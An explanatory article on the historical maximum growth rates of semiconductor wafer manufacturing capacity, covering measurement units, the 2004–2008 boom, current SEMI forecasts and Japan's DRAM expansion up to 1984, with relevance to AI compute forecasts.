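# Historical maximum growth rates of semiconductor manufacturing capacity

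## What chip manufacturing capacity is and how its growth is measured

Semiconductor manufacturing capacity is the amount of silicon that chip factories can process in a given time. The industry counts it in wafers, the thin discs of silicon, now mostly 200 or 300 mm across, on which manufacturers make many chips at once. A count can cover the whole world, a country, a company or a single product, and growth rates vary widely with this scope. World capacity grew by about 5% a year in the second half of the 2010s, while capacity for a single new product has at times more than doubled in a year. A historical maximum growth rate is therefore of little use without its unit, its scope, the starting capacity and the number of years the growth lasted.

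### From blank wafer to working chip

A chip factory, or fab, builds circuits in layers on a wafer. For each layer, machines deposit a thin film, print a pattern onto it with light and etch away the film that the pattern leaves exposed. A complex chip takes hundreds of steps and months to make. The OECD's *The chip landscape*, a survey of the world's fabs, calls this stage front-end manufacturing and describes it as the most capital-intensive part of chip production.

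In the back-end stage that follows, manufacturers saw the finished wafer into individual dies, put each die into a package and test it, as EmbeddedRelated explains. AI processors need a more elaborate version, advanced packaging, which joins processor and memory dies in one unit. TSMC, a Taiwanese company and the world's largest contract chipmaker, calls its main version for AI chips CoWoS. Packaging lines have their own capacity, which can grow much faster or slower than fab capacity. The US Code of Federal Regulations' *Semiconductor manufacturing capacity* (2023) measures a fab's capacity in wafer starts per year and a packaging plant's capacity in packages per year.

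### Capacity, starts and utilisation

Installed capacity is the number of wafers that a fab, or a whole industry, could start in a given period with the equipment it has. Wafer starts are the wafers that actually enter production, and utilisation is starts divided by capacity. Semiconductor Digest (2006) reported that in the second quarter of 2006 the world's integrated circuit makers had capacity for 1,744,400 wafers a week and started 1,591,200, a utilisation of 91.2%. Capacity had risen by about 14% in a year and starts by 16.8%, so some of the extra output came from equipment that had been idle a year earlier.

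The OECD states capacity in "wafer starts per month" but means the maximum number of wafers a fab can process in a month. A fab listed in a database at 50,000 wafer starts per month may be starting only 25,000.

Wafer starts vary much more from year to year than capacity does. IC Insights' *Wafer Capacity Forecast to Climb 8.7% As 10 New Fabs Enter Production* (2022) reports that world wafer starts fell 4.7% in 2019 and rose 19.0% in 2021. Capacity rose by only 8.5% in 2021, so a little over half of that year's increase in starts came from higher utilisation. Utilisation reached 93.8%, which left too little spare capacity to repeat the gain. Using the 19% growth in starts to estimate how fast the world can add fabs would therefore overstate the rate by a factor of about two.

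Nor is 100% a hard wall. Design & Reuse's *Semiconductor Capacity Utilization Rising* (2014) divided the wafer shipments of TSMC and its rival UMC by their stated capacity and got 35% for early 2009 and more than 100% for some later quarters, partly because the companies define and time the two figures differently. Manufacturers can also borrow equipment. According to The Decoder's *AI chips are pushing everything else off TSMC's most advanced production lines*, analysts expect TSMC's 3 nm lines to pass 100% in late 2026 because the company is sending some layers of the work to other fabs. (A process node such as 3 nm is a generation of manufacturing technology; the size in the name is nominal.)

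### Wafers of different sizes

Statisticians convert wafers of different diameters to one size by area so they can add them up. A 300 mm wafer has (300/200)² = 2.25 times the area of a 200 mm wafer, so a fab that can start 40,000 wafers of 300 mm a month has a capacity of 90,000 wafers a month in 200 mm equivalents.

Capacity figures are easy to misread because they can be based on different wafer sizes. In *Record Amount of IC Capacity Forecast to be Added in 2021* (2019), IC Insights forecast that the world would add capacity for 20.8 million wafers a year in 2021, in 200 mm equivalents. TSMC's annual report for 2025 puts the company's capacity at just over 17 million wafers, in 300 mm equivalents. The forecast additions convert to 9.2 million 300 mm equivalents, about half of TSMC's capacity, but without the conversion they appear to exceed it.

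Converting capacity from one unit to another doesn't change its growth rate, as long as the starting and ending figures use the same unit. Raw wafer counts can be very misleading when an industry changes wafer size. If a company replaces 100,000 wafers a month with 60,000 that each have 2.25 times the area, its wafer count falls by 40% but its silicon area rises by 35%.

Until 2011, manufacturers pooled their capacity figures through Semiconductor International Capacity Statistics (SICAS), the source of the 2006 numbers above. According to Design & Reuse, there was no reliable global series after SICAS disbanded. Analysts now build world totals from estimates for individual fabs. *World Fab Forecast* (2026), published by the equipment industry's trade association, SEMI, covers 1,612 fabs and lines, including 150 that have yet to start volume production. It draws on company filings, spending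 plans and production schedules. The OECD, which uses SEMI's data, warns that such figures are informed guesses without meaningful confidence intervals and that they probably understate China's capacity. A difference of one percentage point between two estimates of world growth is therefore too small to be meaningful.

### From money to bits

Capital spending, the money that companies put into buildings and equipment each year, buys capacity. Capacity in use yields wafers, wafers yield good chips, and chips hold bits of memory or transistors. For memory, the physical part of this chain is a product of four terms:

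$$\text{bits} = \text{capacity} \times \text{utilisation} \times \frac{\text{good chips}}{\text{wafer}} \times \frac{\text{bits}}{\text{chip}}$$

Each term has its own growth rate, and the growth factors multiply. The growth rate measured at one point in the chain can therefore be several times the rate at another, even when both are correct.

The widest gap is between growth in spending and growth in capacity. SEMI expects world spending on fab equipment to rise by 29% in 2026, to $159 billion, and installed capacity to rise by 5% that year and 6% the next. For 300 mm fabs alone, the rise in spending is 31%, according to Evertiq's *300mm fab equipment spending set to reach $227 billion by 2029* (2026). Spending can grow much faster than capacity because each year's spending adds to a stock of capacity built up over decades. If an industry has 100 units of capacity and this year's spending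 adds 5, capacity grows by 5%. If spending rises by 30% next year, it adds 6.5 units, and capacity grows by 6.2%. Five such rises in a row would bring capacity growth to only about 13% a year.

Even that is generous, since it assumes that a dollar always buys the same number of wafers and buys them immediately. C.C. Wei, TSMC's chief executive, says a plant takes two to three years to build, and expanding production takes another year or two (TweakTown, *TSMC can't keep up with AI chip demand*). Some of the money also goes to advanced packaging rather than wafer production. TSMC earmarked 10–20% of its original 2026 capital budget for packaging when it announced that budget in January (Taipei Times, 2026). It has since raised the budget to $60–64 billion, which is 47–56% above the $40.9 billion of 2025 (S&P Global, 2026).

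In 2025, TSMC's revenue rose by 35.9% in dollars, while its capacity rose by 3%. Wafer shipments rose by 16%, from 12.9 million to 15.0 million, so shipments per unit of capacity must have risen by about 13%, and revenue per wafer by about 17%. These last two increases and the 3% rise in capacity combine to give the revenue growth (1.03 × 1.13 × 1.17 ≈ 1.36), so new capacity contributed only a small part of it.

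The number of good chips on a wafer depends on the size of the die and on the yield, the share of dies that work. A 300 mm wafer has an area of about 70,700 mm². Before losses at the edge, that is room for about 700 dies of 100 mm², or fewer than 90 of the 800 mm² that a large AI processor can take up. IC Insights found in its 2019 analysis that good chips per wafer rose by an average of only 0.9% a year from 2000 to 2019, while the number of chips sold rose by 6.5% a year. The industry made more chips mainly by processing more wafers, which accounted for about 86% of the growth in units. Transistors shrank over this period, but designers seem to have used most of the shrinkage to put more circuitry on each chip. The 0.9% average covers everything from tiny power regulators to server processors, so it could hide larger changes in any one type.

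Older statistics on memory output measured in bits can overstate growth in manufacturing capacity. SemiAnalysis' *The Memory Wall* reports that the bit density of DRAM, the standard working memory of computers, once doubled every 18 months, which is growth of 59% a year. Over the past decade it only doubled, which is 7% a year. In the earlier period, a DRAM maker could therefore greatly increase its output of bits with hardly any new fabs.

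The table compares some current growth rates, including three TSMC projections. The company expects its 3 nm capacity to grow by about 25% a year and its CoWoS capacity by more than 80% a year between 2022 and 2027, according to The Tribune's *TSMC projects 70% annual growth in 2nm capacity through 2028*. It expects its 2 nm capacity to grow by 70% a year from 2026 to 2028, according to Focus Taiwan.

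| What grows | Starting point | Period | Growth | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC capital spending | $40.9 billion | 2026, guidance | 47–56% | S&P Global |
| World fab equipment spending | about $123 billion | 2026, forecast | 29% | SEMI |
| World installed capacity | about 1,460 fabs and lines | 2026 and 2027, forecast | 5%, then 6% | SEMI |
| TSMC installed capacity | 17–18 million wafers a year (300 mm equivalents) | 2026, plan | 0% | TSMC |
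| TSMC 3 nm capacity | first year of the process | 2022–2027 | about 25% a year | The Tribune |
| TSMC 2 nm capacity | first full year of the process | 2026–2028 | 70% a year | Focus Taiwan |
| TSMC CoWoS packaging | still only 13,000–16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023, by Epoch AI's estimate | 2022–2027 | more than 80% a year | The Tribune |

All of these rates come from the same building boom. The newest lines have the highest rates because they start from a small base, which makes any addition look large. The zero growth in TSMC's total is surprising because the company also plans to launch five new fabs in 2026. If both figures are right, TSMC must be closing or converting older lines about as fast as it adds new ones.

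### Four ways to add output

Building a new fab raises the wafer count, but slowly, as Wei describes. Adding tools to an existing fab raises it sooner, because the clean room is already there, but only until the floor space runs out.

Conversion means refitting an existing line for a newer node or another product. It does not raise the total number of wafers and may lower it, since newer processes usually require more steps per wafer. But a newer node fits more on each wafer. The American memory maker Micron, in *1γ (1-gamma) DDR5 DRAM*, reports over 30% more bits per wafer than on its previous node. Conversion can also make one product grow very fast at the expense of another, with no change in the total.

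Switching to larger wafers raises capacity measured in wafer equivalents, even where the number of wafers falls. Makers of advanced logic and memory can't currently raise capacity this way because they already use 300 mm wafers, the largest size in commercial production. Makers of analog and power chips are still moving up from 200 mm. IC Insights expected ten 300 mm fabs to open in 2022, including one from Texas Instruments for analog devices and two from the Chinese companies CR Micro and Silan for power chips.

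US rules for companies that accept federal chip subsidies make a similar distinction. The Federal Register defines a "material expansion" of an existing plant as a capacity increase of more than 5% that comes from adding a clean room, production line or other physical space, so improved output from existing space does not count.

### Compound growth

For growth over several years, the usual measure is the compound annual growth rate, the constant yearly rate that would give the same total:

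$$g = \left(\frac{V_{\text{end}}}{V_{\text{start}}}\right)^{1/n} - 1$$

where *V* is the quantity and *n* the number of years. TSMC expects demand for AI accelerator wafers to grow 11-fold between 2022 and 2026, according to TrendForce's *TSMC Sees AI Wafer Demand Rising 11x From 2022–2026*. The fourth root of 11 is 1.82, so that is 82% a year.

| Growth per year | Doubling time (years) | Multiple after 3 years | Multiple after 5 years |
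|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 11.9 | 1.19 | 1.34 |
| 10% | 7.3 | 1.33 | 1.61 |
| 15% | 5.0 | 1.52 | 2.01 |
| 20% | 3.8 | 1.73 | 2.49 |
| 30% | 2.6 | 2.20 | 3.71 |
| 50% | 1.7 | 3.38 | 7.59 |
| 80% | 1.2 | 5.83 | 18.9 |
| 100% | 1.0 | 8.00 | 32.0 |

Short bursts of growth are a poor guide to annual growth. Semiconductor Digest (2007) reported that world semiconductor capacity rose by about 6% in the third quarter of 2007. Four such quarters would compound to 26% in a year, but integrated circuit capacity actually rose by 16.3% over the twelve months.

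### Why AI scenarios need the record

People who assess scenarios of rapid AI progress look for historical maxima because those scenarios need computing power to keep multiplying for years, which eventually takes more wafers. Epoch AI's *Estimating the costs of AI chip production* finds that the total computing capacity of AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, far faster than any count of wafers in the tables above, because chips improved and AI took a growing share of existing wafer production. Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to the scenario AI 2027, projects 2.25-fold growth a year through 2027, combining a factor of 1.35 from more efficient chips with a factor of 1.65 from more chip production. In that model, fab capacity on the relevant TSMC lines grows by only about 15% a year, but AI chip production can grow faster because AI chips took at most 3% of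 those lines in 2023. Beyond 2027, Dean expects wafer limits to slow the growth of chip production to about 1.25-fold a year. The room for reallocation is shrinking quickly. The Decoder reports that AI takes just under 60% of TSMC's 3 nm output in 2026 and that analysts expect 86% in 2027. Once the share can rise no further, AI chips can claim more wafers only as fast as companies add capacity, and the fastest past growth is the best evidence of how fast they can add it.

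## How fast world wafer capacity has grown, from industry statistics

In the period covered by detailed quarterly figures, world wafer capacity grew fastest between 2004 and early 2008, rising by about 12% a year for nearly four years and by almost 16% in the fastest twelve months. Every published annual growth rate since 2008 is below 9%. These figures come from three statistical series that cover different companies and kinds of chip, so the record depends partly on which series is used.

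### Who counts the wafers

The great strength of SICAS, the pooled statistics that ended in 2011, was that its data came from the chipmakers themselves. Trade associations in Europe, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and the United States had backed it since 1994, and 27 companies belonged to it by 2009 (SICAS, 2009). Every quarter, each member sent its capacity and actual wafer starts to an outside agent. SICAS published only world totals, so no member could see a rival's numbers. Members calculated capacity as if their lines ran 24 hours a day, seven days a week, and excluded wafers that other companies made for them. Membership was voluntary, however, and the series ended when participation changed. According to *SIA pulls plug on fab capacity report*, the last figure, for the fourth quarter of 2011, was 2.04 million wafers a week.

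IC Insights, an American research firm, makes its own estimate of each fab's capacity and adds up the estimates. According to SEMI's *Industry's aggressive fab expansion plans do not necessarily mean a capacity glut* (2022), the firm began an annual capacity report in 2007 and handed it over in December 2021 to Knometa Research, the company of the analyst who had long run it. Figures under the two names therefore belong to one series.

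SEMI also builds its totals from individual fabs, but it counts more kinds of chip than SICAS's integrated circuit series does. In 2023, discretes (single components such as power transistors) accounted for 4.1 million of SEMI's 29.6 million wafers a month. SEMI's *Historical World Fab Report* (2026) goes back only to 2012, so it doesn't cover earlier booms.

SICAS's and IC Insights' figures for world wafer capacity nearly agreed in mid-2004 but later diverged. Semiconductor Digest's *Fab utilization reaches four-year high in 2Q* (2004) gives SICAS's figure as 1.406 million wafers a week, or 18.3 million a quarter, and IC Insights' estimate as 17.7 million a quarter. IC Insights put capacity at 14.5 million wafers a month at the end of 2012, according to Design & Reuse's *Memory and Foundry Account For More Than Half of Worldwide IC Capacity* (2013), while SICAS's last figure, from a year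 earlier, converts to only 8.8 million a month. About 14% of the IC Insights total was for sensors, discretes and research work, and a year's growth explains a little more of the gap. If both are allowed for, SICAS's data covered perhaps three quarters of the industry.

IC Insights must also have broadened what it counts after 2004, because its two totals differ by a factor of 2.5, while the growth rates published for those years would at most have doubled capacity. Growth rates from a single edition of a series are usable, but a rate calculated from totals in different editions can be badly wrong.

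### The booms of 1995–1996 and 2000

SICAS collected returns during both of these booms, but the tables that Semiconductor Digest reprinted start in 2004. The evidence for earlier years is indirect and consists of how full the fabs were and how long the glut lasted afterwards.

The geographic distribution of capacity was very different during the mid-1990s boom. Japan had 40.2% of world capacity in 1995 and the United States 26.1%, according to Evertiq's *Trends in worldwide semiconductor production capacity*. The boom left a surplus that was still there in late 1998. Dataquest (1999), a market research firm, surveyed contract chipmakers' prices and found two years of price pressure from "a stubborn oversupply condition". Prices of wafers at 0.25 micron, then a leading-edge process, fell by 9–15% between June and October 1998.

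In 2000 the world's fabs were almost full. Villeneuve (2000), in *Fab utilization dips slightly as IC sales soar*, cited VLSI Research's estimate of 97.1% utilisation for September. SICAS put utilisation at 96.4% for the third quarter and 64.2% a year later, after demand had collapsed. Chipmakers still spent 26% of their revenue on fabs and equipment in 2001, a share that, according to Knometa, the industry did not approach again until 2021.

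Gluts and full fabs don't show how fast capacity grew, because both also depend on demand. A 10% increase in capacity creates a surplus if demand is flat, while a 20% increase leaves a shortage if demand rises by 30%. World capacity may well have grown by more than 16% in 1995, 1996 or 2000, so the maximum supported by the later figures applies only to the years since 2003.

In 2002 the industry had a net loss of capacity for the first time in its history, according to IC Insights figures in Electronics Media. Capacity had therefore grown in every earlier year, including during the surplus of the late 1990s and the crash of 2001. The industry soon recovered the loss. SICAS reported capacity of 1.308 million wafers a week in the second quarter of 2003 and 7.5% more a year later.

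### The boom of 2004–2008

Semiconductor Digest's *SICAS* (March 2008) has the full quarterly table. Averaging the four quarters of each year smooths out some noise, and the quarterly changes in SICAS's own release extend the series through 2008.

| Year | Average capacity (thousand wafers a week, 200 mm equivalents) | Growth in capacity | Growth in wafer starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 1,425 | 8.8% | 14.3% |
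| 2005 | 1,563 | 9.7% | 6.5% |
| 2006 | 1,785 | 14.2% | 14.0% |
| 2007 | 2,014 | 12.8% | 13.3% |
| 2008 | about 2,190 | about 9% | – |

Between 2004 and 2007, average capacity rose by 41% and wafer starts by 37%, so the new lines were running and the growth did not come from companies overstating their nameplate capacity. In quarterly figures, capacity rose from 1.406 million wafers a week in mid-2004 to 2.154 million in the first quarter of 2008, or 12.0% a year for three and three-quarter years.

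The highest twelve-month growth rate was for the year to the third quarter of 2007. Semiconductor Digest (2007) first reported it as 16.3%, and SICAS later revised it to 15.7%. Much of that growth came in the second and third quarters of 2007, when capacity grew by 5.3% and then 6.1%. Capacity had fallen slightly in the quarter before, and it grew by only 1.2% in the quarter after. Companies may have recorded new lines in a single quarter although they installed the tools over several, so the 14.2% growth for 2006 as a whole is the more reliable one-year figure.

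Nearly all the late growth was in 300 mm wafers. Semiconductor Digest's *SICAS* (May 2008) gives 300 mm capacity in the first quarter of 2008 as 848,900 wafers a week in 200 mm equivalents, up 57.2%, or about 309,000, from a year earlier. Total integrated circuit capacity rose by only 282,000 over the same period, so capacity on smaller wafers must have shrunk by about 27,000. Counted as actual 300 mm wafers, the industry added capacity for about 595,000 a month that year, equivalent to about 15 fabs each making 40,000 a month.

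The 300 mm lines had started from very little capacity. In the second quarter of 2004, their capacity rose 92.5%, from 26,600 to 51,200 wafers a week, while world capacity rose 2.4%. Part of the jump may also be due to a change in how wafers were counted, since SICAS had begun to count 300 mm wafers separately only at the start of that year.

Contract chipmakers, or foundries, supplied only about 9% of the growth in world capacity between mid-2006 and the end of 2007, though they owned 16% of the base. Their capacity rose from 280,300 wafers a week (Semiconductor Digest, 2006) to 312,500, while world capacity grew by 373,500. In the first quarter of 2008, foundry capacity fell by 4.7%, while capacity on processes finer than 80 nm rose by 14.5%. The companies that ran such fine processes for their own products were mainly memory makers and a few processor makers such as Intel.

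SICAS published no breakdown by product or country, so the memory makers' share has to be inferred. They had a clear reason to move to 300 mm wafers, because DRAM is a standard product that sells on price and a larger wafer lowers the cost of each chip. Once one maker had moved, its rivals had to follow or sell at a loss.

Taiwan was a large part of this. It had more 300 mm capacity than any other country until 2013, according to Design & Reuse's *Taiwan Passes South Korea to Become #1 in Total IC Wafer Fab Capacity*, and it lost the lead largely because the DRAM maker ProMOS closed its big 300 mm fabs. Taiwan's foundries also had 300 mm lines, so the lead was not due to DRAM alone. Rexchip, another Taiwanese DRAM maker, became part of Micron. According to Design & Reuse, Micron gained much of its capacity by buying existing fabs. These purchases did not add to world capacity.

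### Why Knometa has 10.4% for 2008

Knometa's 10.4% growth rate for 2008 is lower than SICAS's 12–16% mostly because the SICAS rates are for 2006 and 2007. For 2008 itself, SICAS data show slower growth than Knometa's figure: about 9% when comparing yearly averages, and only 3% from the last quarter of 2007 to the last quarter of 2008. Knometa does not present 10.4% as a record. It names 2008 as the most recent year in which growth exceeded the 8.6% of 2021, and its series may contain higher rates for 2006 and 2007.

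Incomplete coverage is a more serious worry. SICAS's growth rates describe only its members. If members held three quarters of world capacity and nobody else expanded, 12% growth for members would be only 9% for the world. That is a lower bound, and the actual rate was probably higher, since nothing suggests that non-members had stopped building. A large company joining SICAS partway through would also have raised the total, even if it installed no new equipment. We can't rule this out from world totals, though the close match between SICAS and IC Insights in mid-2004 suggests that SICAS was not missing much capacity at the start of the boom.

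Closures lower any net figure. IC Insights found that chipmakers had been cutting capacity on wafers of 200 mm and smaller since mid-2007, according to Design & Reuse's *IC Companies Close 49 Wafer Fabs from 2009-2011*. An outside analyst may learn of a closure months after the company does, so the two series can place the same closure in different years. The gross figure is a better measure of how fast capacity was built. The 300 mm capacity added in the year to early 2008 equalled 16.5% of all capacity at the start of that period, while net growth was 15.1%.

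SICAS's figure is the more reliable maximum. It comes from companies' reports about their own equipment, the later revision was small, and the separately reported wafer starts rose almost as fast. Knometa's 10.4% is a useful cautious calendar-year rate for a broader set of fabs, but it comes from the year the boom ended.

### The fall of 2009 and the slow decade after it

Capacity for MOS chips, which make up nearly all integrated circuits, began to fall in the fourth quarter of 2008. Silicon Semiconductor's *Slow down continues to surprise* reports a 1.7% drop that quarter, which surprised the consultancy Future Horizons. SICAS then recorded falls of 8.8% and 3.7% in the first two quarters of 2009. Over the three quarters the industry lost about 14% of its capacity, returning to roughly its early 2007 level. Utilisation had dropped to 56.8% by the first quarter of 2009, so companies had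 little reason to keep old lines.

IC Insights reports that world wafer capacity fell 6% over 2009 as a whole, the largest fall on record. It attributes the fall to cuts in capital spending of 29% in 2008 and 40% in 2009, and to companies closing many lines for 200 mm and smaller wafers. Some new fabs also closed. I-Connect007's *92 IC Wafer Fabs Closed or Repurposed From 2009-2017* reports that the memory maker Qimonda failed in early 2009 and became the first company to close a 300 mm fab. Of those 92 fabs, 49 had been closed or repurposed by the end of 2011.

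Growth resumed at a lower rate, which Knometa puts at 8.0% for 2011. Year-end figures from IC Insights imply that capacity then grew by only about 4% a year, from 14.5 million wafers a month at the end of 2012 to about 16.3 million at the end of 2015. (The 2015 total is calculated from the capacity of the ten largest companies, which was 11.7 million wafers a month, or 72% of the world total.) Growth was 4.0% in 2016 and averaged 5.1% a year from 2014 to 2019. The decade ended with another surplus. Utilisation fell from 94% in 2018 to 86% in 2019, and memory makers postponed part of their planned expansion.

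IC Insights' figures for chips and wafers imply that wafer starts grew by about 5.6% a year from 2000 to 2019. Fabs ran closer to full capacity in 2000 than in 2019, so capacity must have grown slightly faster than wafer starts, at perhaps 6% a year. Capacity grew about twice as fast during the 2004–2008 boom as it did over the whole period. Even in 2021, when manufacturers were responding to the chip shortage, it grew by 8.6%, well below the rate during the boom.

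### The current expansion

SEMI (2024) estimated that world wafer capacity grew 5.5% in 2023, to 29.6 million wafers a month in 200 mm equivalents, and forecast 6.4% growth for 2024. Excluding discrete devices, growth in 2023 was about 4.8%, which is more comparable with the older series. Capacity for 3D NAND, the flash memory used for storage, did not grow in 2023, and DRAM capacity grew by 2%, whereas memory makers had apparently led growth in the mid-2000s.

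The forecast for 2024 was accurate. *Capacity tops 42m wpq* (2025) reports that SEMI and TechInsights, a research firm, later put capacity at 42 million wafers for the fourth quarter of 2024, in 300 mm equivalents. That is 31.5 million a month in 200 mm equivalents, which matches the forecast growth of 6.4%. Forecasts are not always this accurate. In August 2004, IC Insights expected capacity to grow by 6.2% in the third quarter and 4.3% in the fourth, but SICAS later recorded growth of 3.5% and 0.8%.

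SEMI (2025) expected the capacity of 300 mm fabs alone to grow by 7% a year from the end of 2024 to 2028, reaching 11.1 million wafers a month. Spending has accelerated since that forecast. In April, SEMI (2026) forecast $133 billion of spending on 300 mm equipment for 2026 and $172 billion for 2029. By October it had raised these figures to $149 billion and $227 billion, according to Evertiq. On 3 December, SEMI (2026) reported that equipment makers' billings in the third quarter were 45% higher than a year earlier.

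SEMI still forecasts that total capacity will grow 5% in 2026 and 6% in 2027, which is consistent with the number of new fabs. It expects 23 new 300 mm fabs or lines to begin operating or ship their first wafers in 2027, up from 13 in 2026. If each eventually starts 40,000 wafers a month, together they will add about 2.1 million 200 mm-equivalent wafers a month, or roughly 6% of the world total. This is only an order-of-magnitude check, because new fabs take time to fill, existing fabs also expand and old ones close. The 20 fabs and lines that SEMI expects companies to begin building in 2026 will mostly add capacity in later years.

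Memory makers' equipment spending is growing much faster than their wafer capacity. SEMI expects their spending on 300 mm equipment to grow by 19% a year from 2024 to 2029, but their 300 mm capacity to rise only from 4.1 million wafers a month in 2026 to 4.2 million in 2027, according to EMSNow. Part of the spending goes toward converting to newer processes.

### What silicon shipments add

Every wafer that enters a fab comes from a silicon supplier, so suppliers' shipments can be used to check the fab databases. Shipments track wafer starts rather than capacity, and they fluctuate more than capacity does. For example, when the last boom collapsed, the research firm Gartner forecast that the area of silicon sold would fall 16% in 2009 and rise 14% in 2010, according to the silicon producer Wacker.

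Silicon wafer shipments are now rising faster than capacity. They were 7.4% higher than a year earlier in the second quarter of 2026 (Evertiq, *Worldwide silicon wafer shipments increase 7.4% in Q2 2026*, 2026) and 13.4% higher in the third, at 3,756 million square inches (Evertiq, *Silicon wafer shipments increase 13.4% in Q3 as AI demand broadens*, 2026). SEMI forecasts that shipments will rise 11.8% over the whole year, to 14,420 million square inches, according to a machine-written brief (DoNews, *SEMI预测2026年全球硅晶圆出货量增11.8%*, 2026). Capacity is growing by about 5%, so the rest of the rise must come from fabs running closer to full capacity or from changes in chipmakers' stocks of blank wafers. The brief lists better utilisation of older processes as one cause.

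The same numbers give a rough check on SEMI's capacity total. A 200 mm wafer is 48.7 square inches, so 14,420 million square inches a year is enough for 24.7 million wafers a month. That would fill only 78% of the capacity SEMI counted at the end of 2024, and a smaller share of today's capacity.

The record silicon shipments of 2022 would have filled at least 88% of SEMI's total capacity. Capacity has since grown by well over 10%, yet the industry will use slightly less silicon in 2026 than in 2022. Either many of the added lines have stood partly idle, or the database overstates capacity. Either way, the 5–6% annual growth that SEMI reports for these years is more likely to overstate the growth in usable output than to understate it. SEMI expects shipments to grow by 5.7% a year from 2026 to 2029, close to its forecasts for capacity.

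### The highest world rates

The table gives the highest growth rates in the SICAS series for periods of one to five years, and the rate for one five-year period that includes the crash.

| Duration | Period | Capacity at the start (thousand wafers a week, 200 mm equivalents) | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | Q3 2006 – Q3 2007 | 1,808 | 15.7% |
| 2 years | Q3 2005 – Q3 2007 | 1,580 | 15.1% |
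| 3 years | Q4 2004 – Q4 2007 | 1,466 | 13.0% |
| 4 years | Q4 2003 – Q4 2007 | 1,340 | 12.1% |
| 5 years | Q1 2003 – Q1 2008 | 1,250 | 11.5% |
| 5 years, with the crash | Q2 2004 – Q2 2009 | 1,406 | 6.4% |

The maximum growth rate falls slowly as the period gets longer, from about 16% for one year to between 11% and 12% a year over five. But the fastest five years began just after capacity fell in 2002 and ended just before it fell again in 2009, and moving the five-year window by five quarters cuts the rate almost in half.

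The industry was also much smaller when it grew at these rates. SEMI's forecast of 7% a year for 300 mm fabs means adding about 660,000 wafers a month each year, slightly more than the 595,000 that SICAS's members added in the year to early 2008. Measured in wafers, companies are already building 300 mm capacity about as fast as they did at the height of the boom. To increase world capacity by 12% in a year from its level at the end of 2024, they would have to add about 1.7 million 300 mm wafers a month, the output of 42 fabs that each make 40,000 a month.

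## Japan's DRAM expansion, 1976–1985

Between 1976 and 1985, Japan's chip industry benefited from rising demand and also took sales from other countries, with DRAM leading the way. Taking sales from other countries can let a national industry grow faster than the world's. Japanese chipmakers' capital spending grew by 42% a year from 1976 to 1983 and then roughly doubled in 1984. Their wafer capacity grew much more slowly, probably by about 25% a year in the early 1980s, as estimated from spending. That is twice the world rate in the boom of 2004–2008.

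### How Japanese firms caught up

In 1980, Japanese companies had about 25% of the world semiconductor market and American companies had more than half, according to *Trends in the Semiconductor Industry* by the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan. By 1986 Japan was the world's largest supplier, and in 1987 its share of the DRAM market reached 80%.

DRAM generations are named for the number of bits each chip holds, so a 64K chip holds about 64,000 bits, four times as many as a 16K chip. Until the mid-1970s, Japanese firms trailed American ones. They had almost matched the 1K chip when American firms released the 4K, and almost matched the 4K when the 16K appeared. Shin (2015), in *Dynamic Catch-Up Strategy, Capability Expansion and Changing Windows of Opportunity*, argues that Japanese firms caught up by developing the 64K chip alongside the 16K. They had the 64K ready in 1979, at nearly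 the same time as the Americans, and in 1981 they had the larger share of its market. Korean firms later used the same strategy.

The change of approach coincided with the VLSI Project of 1976–1980, a research partnership between the Japanese government and the main chipmakers. Historians disagree about how much the project achieved, since only 15–20% of its budget went to joint laboratories. Shin thinks it mattered because it led the companies to focus on manufacturing processes and the next generation of chips.

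Japanese firms' emphasis on manufacturing gave them an advantage in quality and price even before the 64K chip. In 1980 Hewlett-Packard compared 16K chips from three American and three Japanese makers. Chips from the best American firm had six times as many errors as those from the worst Japanese firm, and the Japanese chips were also cheaper.

Japanese firms also moved sooner from 3-inch to 5-inch wafers, which have 2.8 times the area. American firms led the market and had more to lose if the new lines gave poor yields, so they were more cautious.

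### Capital spending up to 1983

Dataquest's *Semiconductor Industry Service 1984-1985 Newsletters* (1985) give spending by "merchant" chipmakers, those that sell chips on the open market. The American figures therefore leave out IBM and AT&T, which made large numbers of chips for their own use.

| Year | Japanese capital spending ($ million) | Share of revenue | US capital spending ($ million) | Share of revenue |
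|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1975 | 52 | 6.2% | 170 | 6.1% |
| 1976 | 143 | 10.0% | 312 | 8.9% |
| 1977 | 163 | 9.4% | 381 | 9.3% |
| 1978 | 318 | 12.8% | 637 | 12.5% |
| 1979 | 521 | 18.5% | 1,023 | 15.3% |
| 1980 | 753 | 19.9% | 1,388 | 16.4% |
| 1981 | 1,009 | 20.9% | 1,357 | 17.2% |
| 1982 | 1,058 | 20.9% | 1,216 | 15.1% |
| 1983 | 1,656 | 24.0% | 1,501 | 15.2% |

From 1976 to 1983, Japanese spending grew by 42% a year and American spending by 25%. Starting in 1975 would raise the Japanese rate to 54%, but 1975 is a poor base because it was a recession year. Exchange rates also distort the figures for individual years. In 1978, Japanese spending rose by 95% in dollars but only about 53% in yen, because the yen rose sharply.

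Shin dates Japan's heavier investment earlier than Dataquest does. He reports that Japanese firms spent 17.8% of their sales on plant and equipment in 1973–1978, compared with 12% for American firms. Dataquest's ratios for 1975–1978 are nearly equal, at 10.4% for Japan and 9.7% for the United States. The two sources may cover different companies, but both show that Japanese firms were investing more heavily by the time they took the lead. Dataquest's ratios for 1979–1983 are 21% for Japan and 16% for the United States.

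The Japanese firms could keep investing when chip sales were weak because they had other businesses. NEC, Fujitsu, Hitachi and Toshiba also made computers, telecommunications equipment or consumer electronics, and profits from these divisions could pay for new fabs. They could also borrow easily from banks, partly because Japan's central bank lent generously to the banks. Most American merchant firms depended on chip sales and cut investment when sales fell. In the 1982 downturn they reduced spending by 10%, while Japanese firms raised theirs by 5%.

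Dataquest found the same contrast in the timing of spending. American spending followed sales by about seven months, while Japanese spending ran about two months ahead of sales, so Japanese firms were either building for the demand they expected or creating sales by building. Demand recovered strongly in 1983, and several manufacturers gained market share because they could start new production sooner than their competitors. That year Japanese merchant firms outspent American ones for the first time.

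### The surge of 1984

Spending rose much faster in 1984. Dataquest's *Riding the Semiconductor Wave into Japan* (1988) lists spending in yen for nine companies from 1984 onward, and the earlier newsletters give the same nine companies' spending in dollars for 1982 and 1983. The table joins the two lists using each year's average exchange rate.

| Year | Nine firms' capital spending (billion yen) | Change | In dollars ($ billion) | Change |
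|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1982 | 232 | – | 0.93 | – |
| 1983 | 351 | +51% | 1.48 | +59% |
| 1984 | 799 | +128% | 3.36 | +128% |
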